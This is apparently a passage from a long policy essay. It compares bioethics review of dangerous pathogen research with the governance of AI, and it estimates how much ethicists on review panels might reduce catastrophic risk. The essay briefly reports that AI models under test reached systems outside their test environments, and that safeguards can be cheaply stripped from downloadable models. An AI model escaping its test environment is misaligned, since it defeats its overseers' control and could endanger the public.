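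This exemption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, which lets officials refuse to fund a laboratory experiment partly because its results would be an information hazard. A computer model that produced the same information would fall outside the ban. The exemption is practical in that most computational biology is harmless and a digital design cannot itself infect anyone. But someone who did not create the design and has no federal grant could still misuse it, as they could a published paper.

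The government partly covers the gap by checking orders for synthetic DNA. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to Nextgov. NIH's rules are narrower and apply to its own grantees. According to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, by 13 July 2027 grantees must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers who follow the national screening policy, and by 11 October 2027 they must do the same for machines that make it. Someone with private money could still look for a supplier who does not screen.

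### Whether the policy has taken effect

The policy gave agencies until about 18 October 2026 to set up the federal panel and until about 17 November to issue guidance to universities. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* said the policy was due to be implemented in mid-November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their local committees.

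The new system did not appear to be running on time at NIH. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had said that the suspension of potentially dangerous projects would end only when the guidance and the panel were both in place. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes, with no NIH guidance on it, and described the NIH projects as paused. NIH's virologists were effectively under a ban, with no working procedure for getting a project cleared. Other agencies may have moved faster.

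### Supporters and critics

Wain-Hobson, who has written weekly essays on risky virology since January 2024, calls several parts of the policy excellent. He likes that it bans work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, makes the lead scientist responsible, and reviews uncertain cases instead of relying on a list, because no list could anticipate everything biologists will think of. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Vangie Dennis, a consultant on surgical care, said the policy highlights the importance of careful oversight and transparency.

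The American Society for Microbiology, whose members do much of this research, said the categories are so broad that stopping work in them would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead. He also saw some good in the policy, as a step towards getting other countries to meet American standards. The society has an obvious interest in the matter, but the categories are broad. One of them is changing which hosts a virus can infect, and researchers sometimes do that to study a human disease in mice. Whether such a project is banned depends on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences".

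Better training would reduce accidents, but it would not stop someone else from using the published results. A ban on federal funding also does not stop companies that take no federal money. The policy only encourages such companies to adopt similar oversight and warns that they may otherwise lose eligibility for federal funding later. According to the policy, stopping all of this research would take a new statute.

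Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant in San Francisco, asked what gap another committee would fill "and who chooses who sits at the table". The gap is fairly clear, since the previous panel reviewed three projects in five years. Under the policy, the funding agencies choose the members. The policy would let them appoint either an ethicist who has spent years on third-party risk or a lawyer from their own compliance office.

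## Bioethics as a model for governing AI

People who wanted to govern AI first borrowed the principles of bioethics, because a company or government can adopt a principle without spending money or passing a law. Some also copied the practice of reviewing research before it starts, and a few companies appointed advisory boards. Review changed some university projects because a funder required the review. The rules governments and companies are now making for the most powerful AI systems draw more on auditing and the oversight of dangerous biology than on ethics committees.

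### Borrowed principles

The clearest borrowing from bioethics came in 2018 from AI4People, a group of mostly European experts with a scientific committee chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They compared 47 principles for AI from six documents and found that most fit under the four principles that Beauchamp and Childress had used for medicine. They added a fifth, explicability, which means that people should be able to learn how a system reaches its results and who is accountable for them.

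Explicability makes it possible to check the other four principles. If a bank's software rejects a loan applicant, she can't show that the decision was unfair without finding out how the software made it. AI4People also made 20 recommendations, including a European agency to evaluate AI products, perhaps modelled on the one that evaluates medicines. Drug regulators can keep a product off the market, so this idea would have given AI governance far more of the power found in medicine than the principles did. But people copied the principles instead. The European Commission's expert group used four of the five in 2019, leaving out beneficence.

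In the same year Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who worked on health ethics in Zurich, examined 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68 and avoiding harm in 60. Only 41 mentioned doing good and 34 mentioned freedom or autonomy, and no principle appeared in all 84. AI ethics therefore resembles medical ethics less than the AI4People framework suggests. Transparency, the most common principle, is not one of medicine's four, and autonomy, which in practice comes first in research on human subjects, appeared in fewer than half of the documents. The documents also differed on what the shared principles meant and how to apply them, which supports Mittelstadt's doubts about relying on principles.

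### Two proposals for a Belmont Report for AI

In February 2024, Kristen Greene and four colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, proposed applying the Belmont principles to all AI research that involves people or their data. Respect for persons would require developers to get consent from the people whose photographs or posts they collect from the web to train a model, and beneficence would require them to design studies to minimise the risk to those people.

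Justice would take on a partly new meaning. The Belmont commissioners worried about researchers putting vulnerable people into risky studies because those people were easy to recruit. Greene and her colleagues worry more about leaving people out of training data, because a face-recognition system trained mainly on one group is worse at telling members of other groups apart.

The paper proposes no new body, law or penalty. "We're not advocating more government regulation," Greene said. "We're advocating thoughtfulness." The paper is not official guidance, and private companies would choose whether to adopt the principles.

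Thoughtfulness is much easier when it means recruiting a wider range of volunteers than when it means asking millions of people for permission to use what they wrote online. A company that asked would end up with less data than a competitor that didn't, so the proposal is least likely to work where asking for consent would change the most.

Consent also covers only part of the problem. In 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* cites the case in arguing that the Belmont principles are insufficient for AI research but can be updated and expanded. The oversight office OHRP held a workshop on the practical difficulties of applying the principles when AI is used in research on people, a much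 narrower subject than the development of AI.

Kevin Patton, a philosopher at the University of Nebraska Omaha, argues in *We need a Belmont report for AI* (2025) that the United States needs both a similar report and the kind of legal infrastructure that produced the original, preferably before AI causes the harms he expects. He thinks the Belmont Report mattered because it had the force of law. That force actually came from a statute and from grant conditions, but he is right to emphasize the legal infrastructure.

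Congress could set up a commission on AI and require a federal department to respond to its recommendations within a fixed time, as it did for research on human subjects in 1974. But the threat of losing federal grants, which helps enforce the rules on human subjects, would not work on a company that trains its models with investors' money. A Belmont Report for AI would need another penalty, such as fines or the withdrawal of a licence.

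Patton expects the Belmont model to gain support from both public and private organisations, and he answers doubts about today's polarised politics by noting that the 1970s were politically divided too. But an AI company with billions of dollars at stake has more reason and more money to resist than the hospitals and universities of the 1970s had.

### Facebook's experiment on its users

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer cheerful posts from their friends, and others saw fewer gloomy ones. People who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote gloomier posts, and people who saw fewer gloomy posts wrote more cheerful ones, but the effects were at most about one word in a thousand. The results appeared in June 2014 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, as evidence of "emotional contagion".

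Nobody asked Facebook's users whether they wanted to take part in the experiment. The Common Rule did not require their consent, because Facebook was a private company running the experiment itself. Two of the three authors had ties to Cornell University, but Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the experiment, because the university's researchers had worked only with results and had not collected the data. Whether a board protected the users therefore depended on which authors handled their data, even though the users would have experienced the same experiment either way.

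After an outcry, the journal published an editorial expression of concern. Facebook announced an internal review process later that year. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) attributes the expression of concern to pressure from the research community.

Bioethicists disagreed about the study. Michelle Meyer and several colleagues defended it in *Nature*, warning that if companies met outrage whenever they published an experiment, they would keep running experiments but stop publishing them. Facebook constantly adjusted its feed for commercial reasons without anyone's consent, so a rule that applied only to published research would have given it a reason to keep its findings secret. A better rule would cover what a company does to its users, whether or not it plans to publish.

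### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring papers to include a section on the possible good and bad effects of the work on society. Researchers could write that the question did not apply if their work was very theoretical. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns about a paper, and the organisers passed flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers.

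The advisers received 13 of the more than 9,000 papers submitted. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed a problematic data set. The ethics process had consequences for those 11 papers, but they were a tiny share of submissions, and the review came after the researchers had finished the work. By then, any dangerous method already existed, and the researchers could post it online.

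Computer scientists may not be good at predicting the social effects of their work. Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their projects. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who dealt with larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields, which is some evidence that projects should involve ethicists or social scientists early.

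Reviewers also have trouble when the field has no settled norms. In 2015 a conference on computer networks considered a study of internet censorship. The researchers had used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge, to test which websites were blocked. After a long debate, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top about its ethical problems, but the statement did nothing for the people whose browsers the researchers had already used.

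NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021. Prunkl and colleagues had worried that requiring such a section might make ethics look like a box to tick at the end of a project. A checklist probably increases that risk, though busy authors may at least fill it in.

### Stanford's condition on funding

Stanford University moved the review to the funding stage, when researchers most need support from others. Since 2020, applicants for grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) have had to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they can receive the money. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues designed the process and evaluated its first year in *ESR* (2021).

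Applicants add a statement, usually about a page long, to their proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how the project's design will reduce them. This explanation became compulsory because some early applicants merely argued that the risks were unlikely.

HAI then chooses the proposals it would like to fund, based on scientific merit, and sends them to a panel of professors from departments such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two members read each proposal and privately rate their concern from one to five. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some at once and asks the applicants behind the others to respond in writing or in a meeting, sometimes more than once. It then recommends whether to release the money, but HAI makes the final decision.

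In the first year the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised a risk that the applicants had missed.

One team wanted to build tutoring software that would keep students engaged longer. The panel pointed out that the software might learn to focus on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to work with experts on educational equity and to test the system with different groups. The panel also asked whether schools would use the software to replace teachers, so the researchers agreed to design it for use with a teacher in the room.

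The panel achieved less with a project on sensors that detect stress at work. Employers or repressive governments could use such sensors to monitor people, and the applicants had promised little beyond taking privacy seriously. After a meeting, they committed to explaining the privacy features of their design in every paper. These explanations might influence other engineers, but an employer who wanted to monitor staff could ignore them.

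All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, though 37 per cent of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would repeat it only if they had to. Fifty-eight per cent said that the review had influenced the design of their project. The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a specific change they had made, and two of those described a major change. One engineering team reorganised a project on buildings around protecting privacy. Six other interviewees were at too early a stage to say but expected some influence.

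Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is limited. They did not measure how researchers thought about ethics before the review. Only 23 of the 35 small projects responded to the survey, and a few people had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that did not go through the review, or checked years later whether the harms had occurred. All the respondents worked at one university, and the people who designed the review also published the results, though researchers from outside the panel conducted the interviews.

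The review has continued and grown. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of American academic science, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million in total. The review's four faculty co-chairs included a bioethicist, David Magnus, and a philosopher, Debra Satz. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still required applicants for up to $75,000 to submit an ethics statement with their proposals in August 2026, and listed the panel's recommendation as one of the selection criteria.

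Bias came up in 80 per cent of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. Loss of human control over an AI system is not among the seven most common risks in the letter, which makes sense for projects of this size. The case closest to biosecurity was software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The researchers realised that someone could use it to find poisons, and the panel told them their first precautions were too weak. They consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel, which began writing a framework to address the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is a good example of ethics review finding a security problem, though specialists in chemical weapons might have found it sooner.

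Much larger funders could do the same. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* reports that the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme applied ethics review to every proposal in line for funding, and that outside experts screened many of them. A 2022 US law directs NSF, the agency the Stanford group was writing to, to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it judges proposals. The group suggested adding questions about possible harm to the section where applicants already describe the benefits of their work. It also thought that adding one or two reviewers to an existing panel might take less time than a separate process.

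None of this applies to a company that pays for its own research. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a similar review to something else their researchers want, such as permission to hire staff, but a company would be free to drop that requirement.

### The proposal for a veto

Sahoo and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that ethics bodies have the final say, which Stanford's panel lacks. A committee could block the transfer or deployment of AI research if there were a credible risk of, for example, military use, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups or breaches of international law. On committees that govern surveillance, civil rights advocates and people from the affected communities would have as much power as technical experts and ethicists. Universities could create the committees by revising their contracts, and funders could require them, without waiting for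 a treaty.

The veto would not apply to inquiry or publication. This protects academic freedom but leaves a large gap, because an army can read a published paper without requesting a transfer. It is also unclear whether putting a model's weights online, which lets anyone run the model, would count as publication or distribution. The examples of triggers include neither an engineered pandemic nor a system that its developers can't control.

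Competition is another difficulty. As Sahoo and colleagues themselves point out, when one institution turns down military money, a less scrupulous one takes it. A university with a veto committee would lose contracts in the same way unless its rivals had committees too.

Nuclear inspection and institutional review boards are two precedents cited for AI oversight. International inspectors can report that a country is breaking the rules, but they can't stop it. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Review boards can veto research, but that power depends on federal grants. A veto over AI research therefore looks most practical where a single funder pays for the work. Stanford is close to having one, since its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) would only have to promise to follow the review panel's recommendation.

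### Company boards and the ethicists on the payroll

Google announced an outside advisory council on AI on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. Floridi was one of the eight members. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Her presence would have made the council more politically varied, but the petitioners thought her views disqualified her from advising on fairness. Google had no legal duty to have a council, so it was free to dissolve this one in response to the dispute.

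Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more experienced AI ethics board. In 2022 its members voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project, probably because newspapers reported the resignations. Members can resign only once, and resigning only sways a company that minds the publicity.

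Ethicists who work for AI companies have a different kind of influence. At Anthropic, the philosopher Amanda Askell led the writing of a long document on how its Claude models should behave, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training. At Google DeepMind, the political philosopher Iason Gabriel has studied what AI assistants owe their users and everyone else. Neither came from bioethics. Askell has more direct influence over a product than most advisory board members have had, because the model learns from what she and her colleagues write. But the company pays her salary, so she is not independent of it, and how a model should talk to people is a separate question from whether the company should build or release it.

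In 2024, OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a model's release until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. This is closer to a review board's power than anything Google offered its council. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist.

### Tests, audits and a voluntary accord

The most direct transfer from biology to AI has come through the rules on dual-use research. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) start from the US government's list of worrying experiments, such as those that make a pathogen more transmissible. For each experiment, they ask what an AI model trained on biological data would have to do to produce the same result. Developers would then test for that ability before releasing the model.

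Evaluators can run such a test by giving the model a set of questions, trying to coax dangerous help out of it, or comparing people who do a task with the model to people who do it without. Pannu and colleagues want the tests to cover abilities rather than named pathogens, because a model might help someone design a virus that is on nobody's list. They would start with any ability that could cause a pandemic. When they wrote in 2025, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of their examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. Nobody outside the developers had yet published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

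Specialists in health security, law and chemical engineering wrote the article, not an ethics committee. A test can show that a model makes a dangerous task easier, but someone still has to decide how much easier is too much, given what medical researchers would lose if the developer withheld the model. As with gain-of-function research, this is partly a value judgement, and developers now mostly make it themselves. A 2023 US presidential order required developers to report the largest biological models to the government, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act exempts models used only for scientific research.

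Some developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. An evaluator present during training could notice a problem months before an outsider who sees only the finished model. But she would depend on the company for access, much as members of a university's review board depend on the university for their jobs.

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest developers of frontier AI (the most capable models). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each company must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Developers covered by the Illinois law must also let employees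 report dangers anonymously and update them monthly on their reports.

The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, adds that the company must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* states that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

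These terms address some of the conflicts of interest that critics see in commercial review boards, but not all of them, because the company chooses the auditor and the auditor wants to be rehired the next year. The audit is also narrow in scope. Illinois largely follows California, where developers write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor might correctly find that a company had complied with a weak one.

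The White House accord of 29 September 2026 addresses some of the same issues but is not legally binding. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor what its models can do, including in biology and cybersecurity, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will test the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

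The accord came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and that there is no single testing method, so one company's auditor could pass a model that another's would fail. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that the measures will become law.

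The accord relies on self-regulation. German scientists' organisations wanted the same for dual-use research, but some German institutions then planned no review of their own. The AI companies have a stronger reason to keep their promise, because it is more specific and they made it in public, and Illinois will soon require part of it from any of them that the act covers.

### Who can stop the work

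| Arrangement | Who judges | Expertise sought | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS in 2020 | Conference organisers | Technical reviewers, with ethics advisers for flagged papers | Rejection or revision of the paper |
| Stanford's review | Faculty panel, then HAI | Technology, society and ethics | Changes to the project or, rarely, no grant |
| Veto proposed by Sahoo and colleagues | Committee with binding power | Technical experts, ethicists and affected communities | No transfer or deployment |
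| Capability tests | Developers or outside evaluators | Biology and AI | Safeguards or a delayed release, usually at the developer's choice |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Independent auditor | Frontier model safety | A published report and possible action by the state |
| White House accord | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Not specified | Repairs by the company |

Ethicists have an expected role in the first three rows, which cover conference papers, university grants and a proposal that nobody has adopted, but not in the arrangements for the most powerful models. A company could put an ethicist on the board committee that the accord calls for, and an evaluator could ask one to help decide which test results should delay a release. No rule requires them to do so, though a bioethicist who had spent years on pathogen policy would be a sensible choice for either job.

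The auditors and evaluators can't stop anything either. They can report a problem, and then the company's directors decide how to respond, or in Illinois the state may seek a penalty. The federal government has so far made the clearest use of outside power over a frontier model. In June 2026 it used export controls to make a leading developer temporarily cut off all foreign access to its two most capable models overnight, according to Foley & Lardner's *The AI Republic*, and it later enforced similar restrictions on the company's competitors. The Dutch government had applied the same kind of law to Fouchier's bird flu paper. Export controls work quickly because the government doesn't have to persuade a committee first, but they govern only what leaves the country, so a developer can obey them while training a more dangerous model at home.

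## Whether involving bioethicists lowers catastrophic risk

A bioethicist on a review panel can prevent deaths from dangerous research only if someone submits the project for review and she persuades the panel to make a better decision than it would have made without her. The scientists then have to obey the decision, and nobody else can go on to do the same experiment in a worse laboratory.

The first step, getting dangerous research in front of a panel, has often failed. The federal panel for pandemic pathogens reviewed only three projects in five years. There is hardly any evidence on the second step, whether an ethicist changes a panel's decisions, because nobody has compared decisions made with and without one. At Stanford, a few AI researchers named changes they had made because of ethics review, but a whole panel had reviewed their projects, not an ethicist alone, and most of the projects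 were far less dangerous than a pandemic virus.

American scientists have a strong reason to obey because they could lose their funding, but the work can move to a privately funded laboratory. The July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research, published by ASPR, requires a university that takes federal money to report to the government each year any such research it does with other money. Officials will therefore learn of some projects that the policy gives them no power to stop. A company without federal funding doesn't have to report anything.

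### Threats that no committee sees

Governments don't submit their biological weapons programmes to ethics review. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists 11 states that ran offensive programmes in the twentieth century, and for most of the century at least one was active. The Soviet Union kept working on deadlier and harder-to-treat agents until 1992, 17 years after the treaty banning biological weapons came into force. It hid the programme from the rest of the world, so an ethicist could not have reviewed it.

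Small groups and lone attackers avoid review too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in 1993, but the attack failed so completely that the police learned of it only after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo metro in 1995. The American anthrax letters of 2001 are a less clear case, because the FBI's suspect worked in an army laboratory whose experiments a committee could have reviewed, although whoever posted the letters did not submit the plan for review.

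An AI system that acts without permission would not ask a review panel for approval. AI models under test have already got into computer systems outside their test environments. If one tried to order DNA, the supplier might refuse, but a review panel would find out only afterwards, if at all.

### An estimate with invented numbers

A simple formula puts the steps together:

Expected deaths avoided = H × s × q × e − D

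H is the expected number of deaths from a year's research on dangerous pathogens, through accidents or misuse of the results. A share s of those deaths comes from projects that a panel reviews. An ethicist has a probability q of improving the decision on a project, and the better decision removes a share e of the project's risk. D is the number of deaths that the ethicist's involvement adds by delaying vaccines and treatments.

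The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose the year's research has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 100 million people, so H is 100,000 expected deaths. If s is 0.3, q is 0.05 and e is 0.5, the ethicist prevents 0.75 per cent of those deaths, or 750, before subtracting D. Suppose also that the reviewed projects would lead to vaccines and treatments that save 10,000 lives a year. A 27-day delay would then lead to about 750 deaths, offsetting the 750 prevented.

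| Case | s | q | e | Deaths avoided before subtracting D | Delay that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 750 | 27 days |
| The panel sees mostly the safer projects | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 125 | 5 days |
| The ethicist is more persuasive | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3,000 | 110 days |
| The work moves to riskier laboratories | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.2 | −300 | No gain to cancel |

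In the last row, the panel cancels a project on the ethicist's advice, but there is a 60 per cent chance that another laboratory does the experiment at twice the risk. This raises the expected risk to 1.2 times its original level, so e is −0.2. A more persuasive ethicist would raise the expected risk further.

Bad advice lowers q, so an ethicist who improves 7 per cent of decisions and makes 2 per cent worse by the same amount has a q of 0.05. Under the starting assumptions, even an ethicist who improved every decision could prevent only 15 per cent of the deaths, because 70 per cent come from projects the panel never sees and a better decision removes only half the risk from the rest.

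D is probably small if the panel would have met anyway. If the ethicist were responsible for all of the new federal panel's 90 days, about 2,500 people would die because of the delay in this example, more than three times the gain. If the ethicist added one day, the number would be 27. The 2026 policy also lets agency heads ask for a faster review in a declared health emergency, when delay is likely to do the most harm, provided the possible benefits exceed the risks.

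Oversight can also delay discoveries while doing little to reduce risk. In July 2025 NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments under the president's order on gain-of-function research. Reason reported that even critics of such research objected to the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

H is the least certain input. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the yearly chance that this kind of research causes a pandemic anywhere in the world at between 0.016 and 0.8 per cent. They derived this range from the consultants' report for the 2014–17 gain-of-function review, which mostly compared viruses with one another, so even this wide range may be too narrow. They also cite estimates of 4 million to 80 million deaths if an ordinary flu virus escaped from a laboratory. Together these figures put H between 640 and 640,000 deaths a year. The ethicist's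 0.75 per cent would then save between five and 4,800 lives, and a delay of about four hours would cancel the benefit at the low end. Whether the ethicist does any good on balance can therefore depend more on the danger of the research than on the ethicist's ability.

### What a small reduction is worth

Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked whether it is worth spending money to prevent a very unlikely disaster. They considered spending $250 billion over a century to bring every country's health system up to minimum international standards. They assumed this would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 per cent but the risk of human extinction by only 1 per cent, because anyone trying to kill everyone would design the disease to defeat medicine. They estimated the risk of extinction in three ways.

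| Basis for the estimate | Extinction risk in a century | Cost per year of life saved | The same, discounting the future by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Death tolls of past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

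For the second row, they multiplied the chance of a research-related pandemic by a one-in-10,000 chance that it would end humanity, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. For the third, they used the finding that a biological or chemical attack ten times as deadly is only about a third as likely. If that holds at every scale, most expected deaths come from a few enormous events, so preventing small attacks would leave most of the danger.

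The costs in the third column are so low because the calculation includes future people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion. That puts about 16,000 trillion years of life at stake, which they rounded down to 10,000 trillion for the estimates in the table. The last column mostly ignores distant generations, and in it only the survey's figures are as cost-effective as ordinary health spending, where people often consider anything under $100,000 per healthy year of life reasonable.

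By the same arithmetic, ethicists look cost-effective. Suppose ethicists on review panels cost $1 million a year for a century and cut the extinction risk from research by 0.75 per cent. At the risk in the second row, each year of life saved would cost between 2 and 83 cents. But almost anything that slightly reduced the risk would look just as cost-effective, and if ethicists slightly increased it instead, the harm would be just as large. The calculation assumes that ethicists reduce the risk, so it isn't evidence that they do, but it gives a government good reason to find out.

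Baum and Wilson (2013) argue in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* that a person's welfare matters equally wherever and whenever the person lives. Life on Earth could last another five billion years, and longer if people settled other planets, so the harm from a disaster that permanently ended civilisation would go far beyond the deaths it caused. They conclude that people who do or regulate bioengineering should make preventing such a disaster their top priority.

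Some ethical theories don't support preventing catastrophe. If only suffering matters, for example, killing everyone would be the surest way to end it. Baum and Wilson reject such views because hardly anyone would choose to die now to avoid a brief pain later. They also think that people who value the future somewhat less than the present should still worry about catastrophe, especially if it might come soon.

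Their argument is about what to protect and gives bioethicists no special role in protecting it. They favour an international regime for bioengineering because existing treaties only partly cover the field. They also note that bioengineering can reduce other dangers, for instance through algae that absorb carbon dioxide. A panel that accepted their argument would have to consider the catastrophes a project might prevent as well as those it might cause, which requires engineers and climate scientists more than ethicists.

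### Holm's critique of catastrophe talk

Søren Holm (2017) argues in *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* that bioethicists bring up catastrophic terrorism too readily. He finds that they make the same argument about one technology after another. They argue that some people want to cause mass destruction and that the new technology will make it easier, cheaper and simpler to hide. They conclude that terrorists will probably use the technology and that bioethicists must take this very seriously. Holm accepts that such people exist and that a big attack would be terrible, but he doubts that each new technology makes one likely.

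Holm considers the argument a legitimate reason for caution if its claims about a particular technology are true. But he thinks bioethicists also use it to make their own work look more important than other people's, or to frighten readers into accepting mass surveillance and harsh police powers. He adds that a person can write garbage about an important question.

Holm defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, so an attack would have to be about twice as deadly as the 1918 flu. An attack that killed a million people would fall far short of that, but governments would respond with controls so severe that a second, larger attack would be much harder. Holm therefore thinks terrorists are likely to cause a catastrophe only if they succeed on that scale before they succeed on a smaller one.

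That reasoning works better for terrorists who improve gradually than for a virus that spreads by itself, because the first successful attack with such a virus could also be the largest. It also doesn't cover accidents. COVID-19 killed seven times as many people as Holm's imagined attack, yet in 2026 American officials still needed a new law to stop all privately funded gain-of-function work. Governments would probably react faster to a deliberate attack, but perhaps not as fast as Holm assumes.

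Holm also compares bioterrorism with ordinary problems. Dirty water was killing 842,000 people a year, so even terrorism that killed 100,000 a year would rank fairly low. If we count only people now alive, a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that killed 84 million would be about as bad as dirty water. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cautious estimates imply fewer expected deaths a year than that, so much of their disagreement with Holm is about future generations. Holm denies that extinction would be an infinite loss, partly because animals would go on having good lives. Few people would find that reassuring, but he is right that a finite loss doesn't justify unlimited spending on prevention.

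### AI and biological risk in late 2026

In 2017 Holm called the hacker who builds a deadly virus in a suburban garage partly mythical, because laboratory work is much harder than the stories suggest. AI might make that work easier. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research institute RAND, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026) that AI was advancing very fast in biology but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

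The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work is already out of date. In 2025 Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling steps in making a virus. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet, but the two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. Many readers concluded that beginners lacked practical skill and that a chatbot couldn't supply it.

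Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the transcripts and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice. In one task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI help reached the hands-on stage with a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find that AI helps beginners more. However, the people who had the wrong plan might have failed at the hands-on stage even with the right one.

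Safeguards on AI models are also easy to remove. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes tests in which researchers could cheaply remove them from models that anyone can download and that were about as capable as the leading commercial models. Guerra pointed out that information is only one small step towards an attack, since the attacker still needs materials, a working agent and a way to release it. She also said that it is hard to test how much AI helps with the whole process.

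Expert users can already do more. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* thinks AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks but cannot invent a new virus from scratch. The article also says Anthropic has disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These requests were not attacks, but they show that some people are trying to use AI for this purpose.

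### How ethicists compare with other safeguards

In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy for preventing a very large biological attack that uses AI. In RAND's podcast about it (2026), the interviewer described the target as events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. The strategy has nine measures, none of which is ethics review. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands checks on people who buy biological materials. Two involve monitoring for signs of misuse and sharing warnings, and the other three rely on early warning, tracing the attacker and responding quickly to an outbreak.

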